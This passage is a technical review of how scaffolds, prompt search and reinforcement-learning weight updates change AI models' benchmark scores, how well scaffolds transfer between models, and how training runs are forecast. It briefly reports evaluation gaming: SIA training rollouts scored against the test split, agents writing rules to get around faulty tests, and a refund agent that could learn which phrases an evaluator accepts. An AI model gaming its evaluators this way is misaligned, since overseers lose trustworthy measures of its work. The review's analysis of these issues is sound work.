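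ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's scores with two scaffolds on the same unpublished games. The Standard scaffold sends the model a history of what it saw and its visible replies. When the history gets too long, the scaffold drops the oldest turns, so the model keeps only what it has written into its recent notes. The Provider Adapter scaffold also sends back the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and it summarizes old turns instead of dropping them. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

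Those two runs used different settings for how long the model reasons. When the settings matched, the gap ranged from 36 points at the highest to just over 80 at "low". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort (96.7%) than with the Standard scaffold and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

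This is strong evidence that a scaffold can greatly change a frozen model's score, since the model, the games and the scoring all stayed the same. It doesn't show that the better scaffold gave Astra a new skill. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) used invented tasks to show how much accuracy an agent can lose when its scaffold discards old turns. The agent learns a fact early on and later has to pick it from ten options. With the full history, a low-cost OpenAI model chose correctly in all 200 episodes. With a shortened history and no way to look the fact up again, it chose correctly in 15 of 200, about the rate expected from guessing. When it could look the fact up, it was right every time.

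Lencevicius then examined what caused the gap on ARC-AGI-3, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The two scaffolds were 63 points apart, so the model could already play the games much better than it did with the Standard scaffold. Summarizing old turns closed 86% of the gap when the prompt also invited the model to take notes, and 43% when it didn't. Adding the hidden reasoning to the version without the invitation closed the rest. These percentages are rough because each configuration was run only once per game, but they suggest that much of the gap came from lost information.

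A better-known comparison is less sound because its baseline may come from a separate evaluation. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scaffold from the company Prime Intellect raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%. The launch post by Karten, Zhang and Thomas says the higher score used Claude Opus 5. The lower figure matches the verified score of 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026), which ARC Prize measured in its own test at one reasoning setting.

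The two scores come from different games. ARC Prize bases its verified scores on unpublished games, while Agentpedia, a third-party guide, says the 95.5% came from the 25 public ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize doesn't consider public-set scores a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games. NVIDIA reports a perfect score on all 183 public levels with another scaffold. The public games may also be easier. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on them with the official scaffold, compared with an official score of 7.8%.

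Scores on public and unpublished tasks don't always differ so much. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the scaffolded system described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. But this small gap is a poor guide to the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, because their designers concluded from the earlier benchmarks that private tasks need to differ in kind from the published examples.

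The rules differed too. Prime Agent gives the model a Python interpreter that keeps its data from one turn to the next, while the Standard scaffold has no tools. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can simulate thousands of moves in Python without adding to its action count. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the official scores provide context for their result but don't isolate the scaffold's effect. The 95.5% indicates what Opus 5 can do on the public games with those tools, but the 65-point difference doesn't measure how much the scaffold contributed.

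In a closer comparison, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping its hidden reasoning and summarizing old turns, without changing the model.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Same games? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | Yes, unpublished | How the scaffold treats earlier turns |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Yes, public | How the scaffold treats earlier turns |
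| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 95.5% | No | The games, the tools and who ran the test |

### When a loop writes the scaffold

People designed the scaffolds that ARC Prize and OpenAI compared, so those results don't show what an improvement loop would produce. A loop also runs each task many times, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by giving the same budget to a loop that rewrites the scaffold and to methods that leave it unchanged. They ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives average success rates, first when the agent had to judge its own work and then when it could use the benchmark's tests.

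| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Best of five attempts with the original scaffold | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt with the evolved scaffold | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The comparison with tests favours repeated attempts, because that method uses the tests to choose from five tries while the evolved scaffold gets only one. But the loop still trails, at 79.0%, when a success in any of five attempts counts. A third method, which revises the previous attempt each time, reached 87.1% on that measure.

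Wang and colleagues also evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, chose the best one using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Self-Harness raised scores in all nine of its comparisons. Both results can be true, because Self-Harness used a different loop and mostly weaker models, and it used its held-out tasks to help decide which edits to keep. Wang and colleagues suspect that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks a model can solve, in which case a better scaffold would add little.

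On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Wang and colleagues compared an agent that rewrote its own memory, skills and tools while it played with one that kept its scaffold fixed. Both had a budget of 2,000 actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, the self-rewriting agent scored 77.5 on average and the fixed one 43.3. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1. An agent that could rewrite only its memory scored 59.3 with Opus and 25.9 with Terra. Much of the gain therefore came from tools that the agents wrote, such as one that compares successive frames of a game.

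Unlike the Prime Agent figures, these compare scores on the same games, with the same models and budgets. But results on individual games differed widely from the average. With Opus 4.8, self-editing raised the score on one game from 14.2 to 100 and lowered it on another from 18.5 to 3.6. Each scaffold was used only on the game the agent wrote it for, so the scores don't show whether any of the tools would help elsewhere.

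### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. Across six benchmarks, GRPO averaged about 49 using 24,000 rollouts on each, while GEPA averaged 54.9 using at most 7,100. GRPO did better on AIME competition maths, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with Agrawal as one of three joint first authors, qualifies this result by stating that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from training the weights. The rollout budget may explain much of the difference, because GEPA's written feedback lets it improve after far fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning needs. Tiwari and colleagues let reinforcement learning run until its score levelled off or it reached 1,500 steps. Their tasks and training method also differ from those in the GEPA paper,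 so this explanation is plausible, but the two papers don't provide a controlled test of it.

The main experiment in *Learning, Fast and Slow* combines the two methods. GEPA first evolves four or eight prompts for the current model. The training program then updates the weights six times, dividing each question's rollouts equally among those prompts. GEPA then starts again with the updated model. Rollouts with different prompts belong to the same group, so training can reinforce answers that did well because of a better prompt as well as those that did well through chance in sampling.

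To compare final performance, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each run's accuracy and estimated the level it was approaching:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the accuracy after an amount of training C, R₀ is the accuracy at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of training at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

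| Task | Ceiling, weights only | Ceiling, prompts and weights | Speed-up to the best weights-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0× |
| Maths | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4× |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0× |

The ceilings are extrapolated beyond the last training step, so they are less certain than the scores the runs reached, but the combined method also had the higher peak on all three tasks. The speed-up counts only weight updates, not the rollouts that GEPA uses between them. The combined method also has help that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks, because a separate frozen model writes the new prompts. Still, the result agrees with the SEAL experiment, where a better prompt and a weight update each added something that the other had not.

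### What SIA's weight updates added

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer more direct evidence that weight updates can do things scaffold edits can't. Hebbar and colleagues tested the SIA system on three tasks. One of them, LawBench, involves identifying which of 191 charges applies to the facts of a Chinese criminal case. The first scaffold got 13.5% right. Scaffold edits raised this to 50.0% and then stopped helping, so SIA switched to training a LoRA adapter for gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy reached 70.1%. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates build "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

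The scaffold reached 50.0% after SIA rebuilt it around a separate text classifier. This much simpler program counts short sequences of characters in each case and learns from labelled examples which counts go with which charge. The language model stayed frozen, but the classifier's weights were newly trained. Elsewhere, the paper describes the classifier as re-ranking charges that the language model had proposed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Either way, the 50.0% doesn't measure what gpt-oss-120b can achieve through prompting alone.

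In each training rollout, the model wrote a program to classify the cases, and the reward depended on whether the program's answers were right, so the weight updates didn't simply teach the model to recognize charges. Training found a better program than the scaffold edits had. But because a program is text, an engineer could save the best one in the scaffold, restore the original weights and get the same accuracy, unless the program calls the trained model.

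The same objection applies to the other two tasks, which also produce code. In one, SIA had to remove noise from measurements of gene activity. The first trained version of the model added two lines that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones, and the quality score rose from 0.241 to 0.289. Hebbar and colleagues stress that the scaffold loop never proposed this step, but a scaffold could contain it. In the other task, SIA had to write a fast kernel for a protein-folding program. Scaffold edits reduced the running time to 12,483 microseconds and weight updates to 1,017. The best earlier kernel took 1,161 microseconds, less than a tenth of the time at which the scaffold loop had stalled.

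A more serious problem is that the 70.1% on LawBench may not measure accuracy on unseen cases. According to the paper, the programs in the training rollouts ran against the test split, the same 913 cases that provide the final score. If so, training rewarded programs that did well on the test. The paper also describes the test cases as held out, which is hard to reconcile with training on their results. The 50.0% may also be too high, because the component that edits the scaffold reads logs and scores from what the paper calls the evaluation dataset.

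After the scaffold edits had stalled, Hebbar and colleagues also allowed additional attempts during the weight updates. They do not report a run in which the frozen model wrote the same number of extra programs, or one with weight updates alone. A control for extra attempts matters because Wang and colleagues found that repeated attempts alone beat the evolved scaffolds on Terminal-Bench.

*SIA-W*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same system, reports smaller gains from adding weight updates. The LawBench gain is 16 points instead of 20.1, and the kernel's running time falls by 19% instead of 91.9%. The abstract doesn't explain the difference. SIA is still an example of a loop that made further progress on its own evaluators by switching from scaffold edits to weight updates, but it doesn't establish that more scaffold edits couldn't have achieved the same progress.

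### Whether the base model limits training too

The argument that a frozen model limits its scaffold has a counterpart for weight updates. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model has already produced, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As with best-of-n sampling, even a small chance of solving a problem adds up over many attempts.

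Training can raise this measure for small k and lower it for large k, as a hypothetical test with one easy and one hard problem shows.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, chance per attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Hard problem, chance per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with 1 attempt | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, added new abilities.

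A simple scaffold that samples many answers from the base model may solve more problems than the trained model if a reliable test can identify a correct answer. But sampling hundreds of answers per problem takes a lot of compute, and many tasks have no such test. The trained model is the better choice when the system gets only one attempt and nothing can check it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k also rewards lucky guesses. Answers in competition maths are often short whole numbers, so in hundreds of attempts a model may hit the right one through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on competition maths even with many attempts.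 This weakens the case for the crossover in maths, but it depends on the judging model's accuracy. Lucky guessing explains less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and is much harder to guess.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weak. On some maths benchmarks where the base model was already strong, the trained model did worse than it when both were allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

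A run of failures can't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt still fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. But a solution that hasn't turned up in hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who can make only a few, and training that makes it common extends what the system can do in those few attempts.

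## Whether a scaffold found with one model works with another

Each gain described so far came from a particular model using a particular scaffold. A company that switches to a newer model can keep its scaffold, but the rollouts that shaped it all came from the old model. An explanation of the refund policy should help any model that can follow it, but a line that stops one model from deleting its own files may do nothing for a model that never deletes them.

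### What it means for a scaffold to transfer

People who say a scaffold transfers may mean that it still helps the new model, that it still beats the other available scaffolds, or that it is the best scaffold for the new model, so a fresh search would find nothing better. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the invented scores below show. A loop running model A found the scaffold in the third row.

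| Scaffold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain starting scaffold | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Hand-written scaffold | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| Found with model A | 62 | 66 | 44 |
| Found with the model in that column | 62 | 75 | 47 |

Model B scores 6 points higher with the scaffold found with model A than with the plain one, but the hand-written scaffold would add another 4. A test against only the plain scaffold would not show that the hand-written one is better. Model C scores higher with A's scaffold than with either alternative, though a new search using C would add another 3 points. If transfer is measured as the share of A's 22-point gain that the other model also gets, it is 6/22 (27%) for B and 14/22 (64%) for C.

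Filling in the whole table requires searching for a scaffold separately for each model, then running every model with every scaffold. Published experiments usually cover only part of it.

### Agents found with GPT-3.5

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents that Meta Agent Search found for the ARC puzzles with GPT-3.5 and ran them with three other models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Its first row gives each model's highest score with any of five hand-designed agents.

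| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

All three agents still beat simple step-by-step prompting on every model. It is less clear whether they kept their lead over the best hand-designed agent. The agent with the highest GPT-3.5 score fell slightly behind it on both Claude models, though by less than the margin of error. Hu and colleagues describe the discovered agents as consistently better, but that is true only of the other two.

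The three agents scored almost the same when run with GPT-3.5, and their order reversed on every other model. With Claude Sonnet, the agent that had ranked first on GPT-3.5 scored almost 10 points lower than the one that had ranked third. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is bad at judging and refining answers, so it needs an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more refinement. None of the three agents came from a search with Claude or GPT-4, so even the best of them may fall short of what those models could achieve.

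The papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine and GEPA also report gains that survived a change of model.

Scaffolds that people write for one company's models can also work with another's. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, compared three scaffolds: a 49-line starting scaffold, Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models, and a scaffold that each model had evolved for itself over five rounds. On held-out tasks from five benchmarks, GLM-5.3, another company's model, averaged 53.8% with the starting scaffold, 58.9% with Claude Code, and 59.0% with the scaffold it had evolved.

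A model's own scaffold can also be much worse than one that engineers wrote. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged 37.2% with the scaffold it had evolved, 46.5% with the starting scaffold and 54.8% with OpenAI's Codex. The last row of the invented table assumes that a search with the new model succeeds, but Luna's search failed.

### Evidence that the benefit depends on the model

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They did 105 optimization runs on five benchmarks, in which a coding agent could rewrite any part of another agent's program, with a budget of eight full evaluations. The best configurations gained about 8–9% on average on the three benchmarks that reward tool use and almost nothing on the two that test reasoning. They list "fragile cross-model generalization" and a strong bias toward editing prompts instead of the agent's structure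 among the main weaknesses. The two may be connected, since it is easy to write a prompt that corrects one particular model's mistakes.

In the Self-Harness experiments on Terminal-Bench, the loop started from the same scaffold for each of three models but kept different corrections for each. GLM-5's were instructions to make environment changes last across shell sessions and to move on from exploring to building. Qwen3.5's were instructions to check for missing Python modules before starting, never to retry a failed command unchanged, and to take at most three exploratory steps before changing something. Zhang and colleagues conclude that good scaffold design is inherently specific to the model.

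Their experiments don't establish that conclusion, because every comparison is within a single model. The edits show that the three models failed in different ways, but GLM-5's edits might have helped Qwen3.5 too. A second search with the same model might also have produced different edits. When Xu ran the same search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the average scores were within a point of each other, but three of the five benchmarks improved in some runs and got worse in others.

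On AppWorld, the three Self-Harness searches, run with MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, all added similar guidance about reading every page of a list. The simulated apps return long lists one page at a time, and the models often acted after reading only part of a list. In one task, MiniMax M2.5 requested money from all seven people in a group although four had already paid. Its revised scaffold made it read every page of transactions and ask only the other three. The guidance describes how the apps work, so it should help any model that doesn't already read every page.

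### Why some models gain more than others

Even a scaffold designed for a particular model may not help it much. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, measured how much six models gained from updated scaffolds. The updates were skills, which are stored instructions an agent can load for a certain kind of task. On one benchmark, they also included prompts and memories. The table shows each model's success rate, in percent, before and after the updates.

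| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

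Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-tier models gain most, which fits the first two benchmarks well. On SkillsBench, however, the mid-tier Qwen3-235B gained least, and the weakest model gained as much as the strongest. All the gains are also somewhat inflated, because each is the largest of three gains obtained with different proposers.

Strong models may gain less because they already solve many of the tasks. Weak models have plenty of room to improve, but they often don't use what the scaffold offers. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. In one run it picked the right skill, but the software didn't recognize the request to load it because it was inside a longer command. When Qwen3-32B loaded a skill, it followed its instructions 14% of the time, according to a judging model, compared with 76% for Opus. Loading and following are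 separate problems, since Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time.

Qwen3-32B also followed the instructions less closely as it worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

Each model in this experiment used a scaffold evolved from its own runs, so the results don't measure what happens when a scaffold moves from one model to another. But they suggest that if a company moved a library of skills from Opus 4.6 to Qwen3-32B to save money, the cheaper model would probably not read most of it.

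Which model wrote the updates mattered much less. Lin and colleagues kept three task-solving models fixed and tried seven models as proposers. On each benchmark, the average gains with the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by 3.8 points, and those by Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. In one data-processing task, Opus scored 0.67 without a skill because it left out a necessary filter. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either Qwen or Opus, and the two skills gave the same steps in slightly different words. A weak model can therefore write a procedure that helps a much stronger one.

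This is compatible with Xu's finding that GPT-5.6 Luna's own edits lowered its score by 9 points. Luna could rewrite all the code that ran it, and the loop accepted any version that worked, regardless of its score. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the proposers could change only skills, prompts and memories. An agent can ignore a bad skill, but it can't avoid a fault in the code that handles its conversation history.

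### When the same model's weights move

A scaffold can also become less suited to a model as the model is trained. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on HoVer-hard, a task that requires checking claims against several documents. After evolving the model's prompts and weights together, they paired the trained weights with a prompt that GEPA had optimized for the original model.

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy |
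|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | 11.6% |
| Trained | Optimized for the untrained model | 17.9% |
| Trained | Evolved together with these weights | 21.2% |
| Untrained | Evolved together with the trained weights | 10.6% |

The swap lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%, a difference of about 7 of the 221 test problems. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights and the prompt had adapted to each other. But the older prompt, the one for the untrained model, still beat the original prompt by 6.3 points, about two thirds of the 9.6 points that the matching prompt added.

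In another experiment, the advantage of an optimized prompt disappeared after training. Tiwari and colleagues optimized a prompt for the untrained model, then kept it fixed while training the weights by reinforcement learning. Before training, the prompt raised accuracy at predicting a program's output from 22.8% to 30.2%, and accuracy on HoVer-hard from 2.6% to 10.1%. After training, models with the prompt reached 41.5% and 19.3%, almost the same as the 41.4% and 19.7% of models trained without it. A more extensive initial prompt search made no real difference.

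Tiwari and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning eventually builds into the weights what the prompt had supplied. A scaffold can therefore lose its value even if the new model follows it perfectly, since the new model does as well without it. The same could happen when a developer trains its next model on the kind of task a customer's scaffold was built for.

When Tiwari and colleagues kept updating the prompts during training, the prompts went out of date slowly. Updating them every 48 training steps instead of every 6 reduced final accuracy from 42.8% to 39.9% on program outputs and from 22.9% to 20.4% on HoVer-hard.

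### Moving to other tasks with the same model

A scaffold may also have to work on tasks that the loop never scored. Hu and colleagues tested this too, with three agents that Meta Agent Search had found on multilingual maths problems. On GSM8K, the best of them scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a harder version of GSM8K, it scored 31.2%, compared with 18.0%.

The gain was smaller on tasks less similar to maths. In reading comprehension, the best of the three maths agents scored 71.9, about 6 points more than the best hand-designed agent, but an agent found by searching on reading tasks scored 79.4. On a test of broad knowledge, the three maths agents scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, and the best hand-designed agent scored 65.9%. These differences were within the margin of error, although the agent that did best in multilingual maths scored lower than all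 seven hand-designed agents.

A loop that tests hundreds of edits on the same tasks can end up with edits that suit only those tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to prevent this without restricting which parts of the scaffold the loop could change. Before any scoring, a critic model rejects edits that mention particular tasks or answers. The loop also limits how many separate changes a proposal may contain, and lowers the limit as the run goes on. If it allowed five changes at first and one at the end, it would allow three at the halfway point. To avoid rewarding luck, Xia and colleagues run the starting scaffold repeatedly to see how much its score varies by chance. If an edit raises the score by more than that, it must also satisfy

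ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

where ΔS is the gain in score, ΔC is the relative increase in the tokens the model uses, and β₀ and β₁ are fixed numbers. An edit that makes the agent work much longer therefore has to earn a correspondingly higher score.

Xia and colleagues ran a separate search in each of three fields, using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout, and tested each final scaffold unchanged on other tasks.

| Tasks used for the search | Gain there, in points | Other tasks | Gain there, in points |
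|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 1.1 | 40 held-out Harvey LAB tasks | 2.3 |
| | | Three other workplace benchmarks | 3.5 to 4.7 |
| EngDesign (engineering) | 4.9 | Frontier-Eng (engineering) | 4.3 |

The largest gain on an unseen benchmark is 4.3 points in the paper's abstract but 4.7 in its results. Scores rose on all the other tasks. Four earlier methods, with the same model and budget, also did well on the tasks used for the search, but they kept little of that gain on the unseen workplace benchmarks, and several did worse there than the starting scaffold. The restrictions therefore seem to help, though the size of a gain during the search was a poor predictor of the gain elsewhere. The legal scaffold, for example, gained least on its own tasks and more on every other workplace test.

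A gain averaged over several benchmarks can also come mostly from one of them. The scaffold that GPT-5.6 Sol evolved in Xu's experiment scored 12.5 points more than the starting scaffold across five unseen benchmarks. Nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark on which the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The starting scaffold pasted the full output of every command into the model's input. On BrowseComp-Plus, a broad search could print tens of millions of characters, which exceeded the input limit and ended the run. This happened on 65 tasks, and the evolved scaffold, which cuts long outputs short, answered 57 of them correctly. Xu concludes that an evolved mechanism's benefit on new tasks depends on how often the fault it evolved to fix occurs there.

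*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis by Yusen Hu (2026), studied a harder setting in which the agent sees each task only once and has to learn from earlier tasks. The thesis builds on Agentic Context Engineering, a method that collects lessons in a growing playbook. AppWorld suits this kind of learning because its tasks are related and reuse the same apps. On Toolathlon, whose tasks are harder and more varied, agents that adapted did not consistently outperform those that didn't.

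Yusen Hu then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and 35 also showed a mistake by the agent. Because Hu selected tasks with many failures for the thesis, these numbers don't show how common such problems are across Toolathlon. But lessons may also fail to carry over because an agent that treats every failure as its own mistake may write down a rule for getting around a faulty test, and that rule won't help on the next task.

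### Which edits should travel

An edit that repairs the scaffold itself should help any model that would otherwise hit the same fault. For example, a run fails when a long output exceeds the input limit, however capable the model is. An edit that records how a tool works should also help other models, as should a check that a required file exists, provided the new model acts on the result. An edit that corrects a model's habit should help only models that share that habit.

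Xu's experiment partly supports this. Four models started from the same scaffold, and within two rounds all of them had added limits on commands' output and running time, and a way to shorten the conversation history. Three also added a check that the agent had delivered its work before stopping. Later additions differed more. For example, only GPT-5.6 Sol added a review in which the model examines its finished work without seeing its earlier reasoning. Several models made the same repairs independently, which suggests that the repairs met a common need, but moving one model's repair to another model and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence.

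How an edit is written matters as much as its purpose. All four models shortened the history, but the two GLM models cut down long tool outputs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna deleted whole messages. In some tasks, a simulated customer's requests reach the agent as tool results, so deleting old messages can delete the requests. Luna's first version kept up to 480,000 characters. When missing information made runs longer, Luna mistook the problem for pointless repetition and reduced the limit in steps to 48,000. The share of its runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Any model using this scaffold would lose the same messages, so a generally useful repair can also introduce a fault that affects other models. An edit meant for one model can also harm another. For example, the word limit that Anthropic wrote for the verbose Opus 4.7 lowered Opus 4.6's score as well.

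A correction for one model's habits may be safer to reuse with another model if it takes effect only when the problem occurs. The message that Self-Harness added for Qwen3.5 appears only after a tool call fails, so it would seldom appear for a model whose calls rarely fail. The instruction for MiniMax M2.5 to change course after 50 tool messages appears in every long run, and it could interrupt a different model that was making steady progress. The Self-Harness experiments did not test either edit on another model, but the possibility that they transfer differently is a reason to test each edit separately after a change of model instead of keeping or discarding the whole scaffold.

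### What can be carried over from a weight update

Trained weights are much harder to move between models than text. A LoRA adapter for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns can't be added to one with 4,096. Even if two models have the same shape, an adapter trained to change one model's weights may not have the same effect on the other's.

A developer can instead carry over what went into the training, such as the text, the evaluator and the training program. In the SEAL experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost as much from text written by GPT-4.1 as from text written by its own trained version. Such material can work across models, but each new model needs its own training run, whereas a developer can test a scaffold with a new model immediately.

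A weight update stays with the model on every later task, and it can make the model worse at learning those tasks. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-based models on maths or physics, then started a new round of reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard. The model first trained on maths with ordinary reinforcement learning fell to about zero accuracy within 40 steps of the new round and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run. The model first trained on maths with the combined method, which had changed its weights less, learned the new task almost as well as an untrained model did. After physics, both models could still learn, but the one trained with the combined method reached 24.2%, compared with 19.9% for the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

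## Forecasting the result before the run

Anyone planning an improvement run would want to know in advance both what score the system will reach and what strategy it will use, because the score alone can mislead. For example, a refund agent could go from 60 passes to 80 by applying the policy correctly or by learning which phrases the evaluator accepts.

### Fitting a curve to a training run

The most developed forecasts are for reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that train these models). They fitted an S-shaped curve, which Tiwari and colleagues later used to estimate ceilings. In this curve, accuracy R rises from R₀ towards a ceiling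 A as the amount of computing C grows. C_mid is the amount that yields half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness.

In the largest test, a model with 8 billion weights trained on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. The fit gave an accuracy ceiling of 64.5%, and accuracy in the second half stayed close to the prediction. A later fit to the whole run gave 65.5%.

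This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the improvement came before the forecast began. The fitted values (B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909) give the following shares of the total gain:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

By this curve, the second half of the run could add at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have come close. The choice of curve still mattered, because when Khatri and colleagues fitted the same data with a power law, the usual choice for a model's initial training on text, the ceiling came out at 100%.

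The forecast also came halfway through the run, not before it. In shorter runs, the researchers likewise fitted a curve to the first 8,000 hours to predict the next 8,000. Three repeats of one such run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so the researchers treated differences of up to 2 points as noise.

The curves may be more useful for choosing between training recipes. Two of the runs differed mainly in batch size, the number of rollouts used for each update. According to the fitted curves, the run with 768 rollouts per update had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 hours, compared with 21% for the run with 2,048. But the larger batch had the higher ceiling, 64.5% compared with 61.0%, so anyone choosing by the scores at 5,000 hours would have picked the recipe with the lower ceiling.

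### What the curve leaves out

Each curve applies to one model, one set of training data and one recipe. A larger model matched the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy with a sixth of the training compute, but it needed its own curve. This seriously limits forecasting in a loop where an AI edits the training program, since any edit may require a new curve. For example, storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early recipe but made little difference in the final one. Even a careful measurement of an edit's effect may therefore no longer hold after a few more edits.

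The curve also can't represent a collapse. One GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues link such failures to answers that exceed the length limit. When the limit cut off 10–15% of answers, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. They recommend monitoring that share as a warning sign, which helps an operator stop a bad run but doesn't forecast one before it starts.

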